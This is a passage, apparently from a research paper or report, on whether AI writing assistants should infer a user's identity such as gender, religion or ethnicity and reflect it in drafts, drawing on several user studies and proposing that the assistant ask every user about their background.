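The remedies so far try to keep a model's guesses about a user's identity out of the draft, but some users want the draft to reflect who they are. The man who got dress suggestions from TalkTuner would have been happy with a typical answer for men, so a model that guessed his gender correctly would have been more useful to him than one that ignored gender.

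A draft that ignores identity can still favor the majority. In the editing study, some participants changed the spelling to British English or added religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. One inserted a passage from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Suppose that 80% of the condolence letters a model learned from are secular. If it always writes the most likely kind of letter, everyone gets a secular one, and the religious fifth of its users have to edit theirs or sound like somebody else. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's Indian participants had a similar problem when GPT-4o suggested Christmas as their favorite festival.

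This is a strong argument for reflecting an identity that the user has stated and wants in the text, but a weaker one for letting the model decide what that identity means. An Asian American romance novelist in Hwang and colleagues' study doubted that a model could write authentically about the Asian American experience by drawing on online sources. The novelist's own characters feel authentic because they draw on the novelist's life. With only the information that a user is religious, a model can add a generic prayer, but the user would have to supply the one their grandmother used to say.

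Accuracy alone doesn't justify using a guess in a draft. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated 15 of the 215 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable. One participant described an inference that connected legal records with gender identity as "a little bit of a violation". Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family. That user might not want a team bio to mention children, even if the details were true.

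An assistant needs to know both whether the user has a trait and whether they want it mentioned in this particular document. It could ask, "Would you like the letter to mention your faith?" But if it asks only the people who sound religious, the question itself depends on a stereotype. The assistant can avoid guessing who the user is by asking everyone, "Is there anything about your background or traditions that this letter should reflect?"
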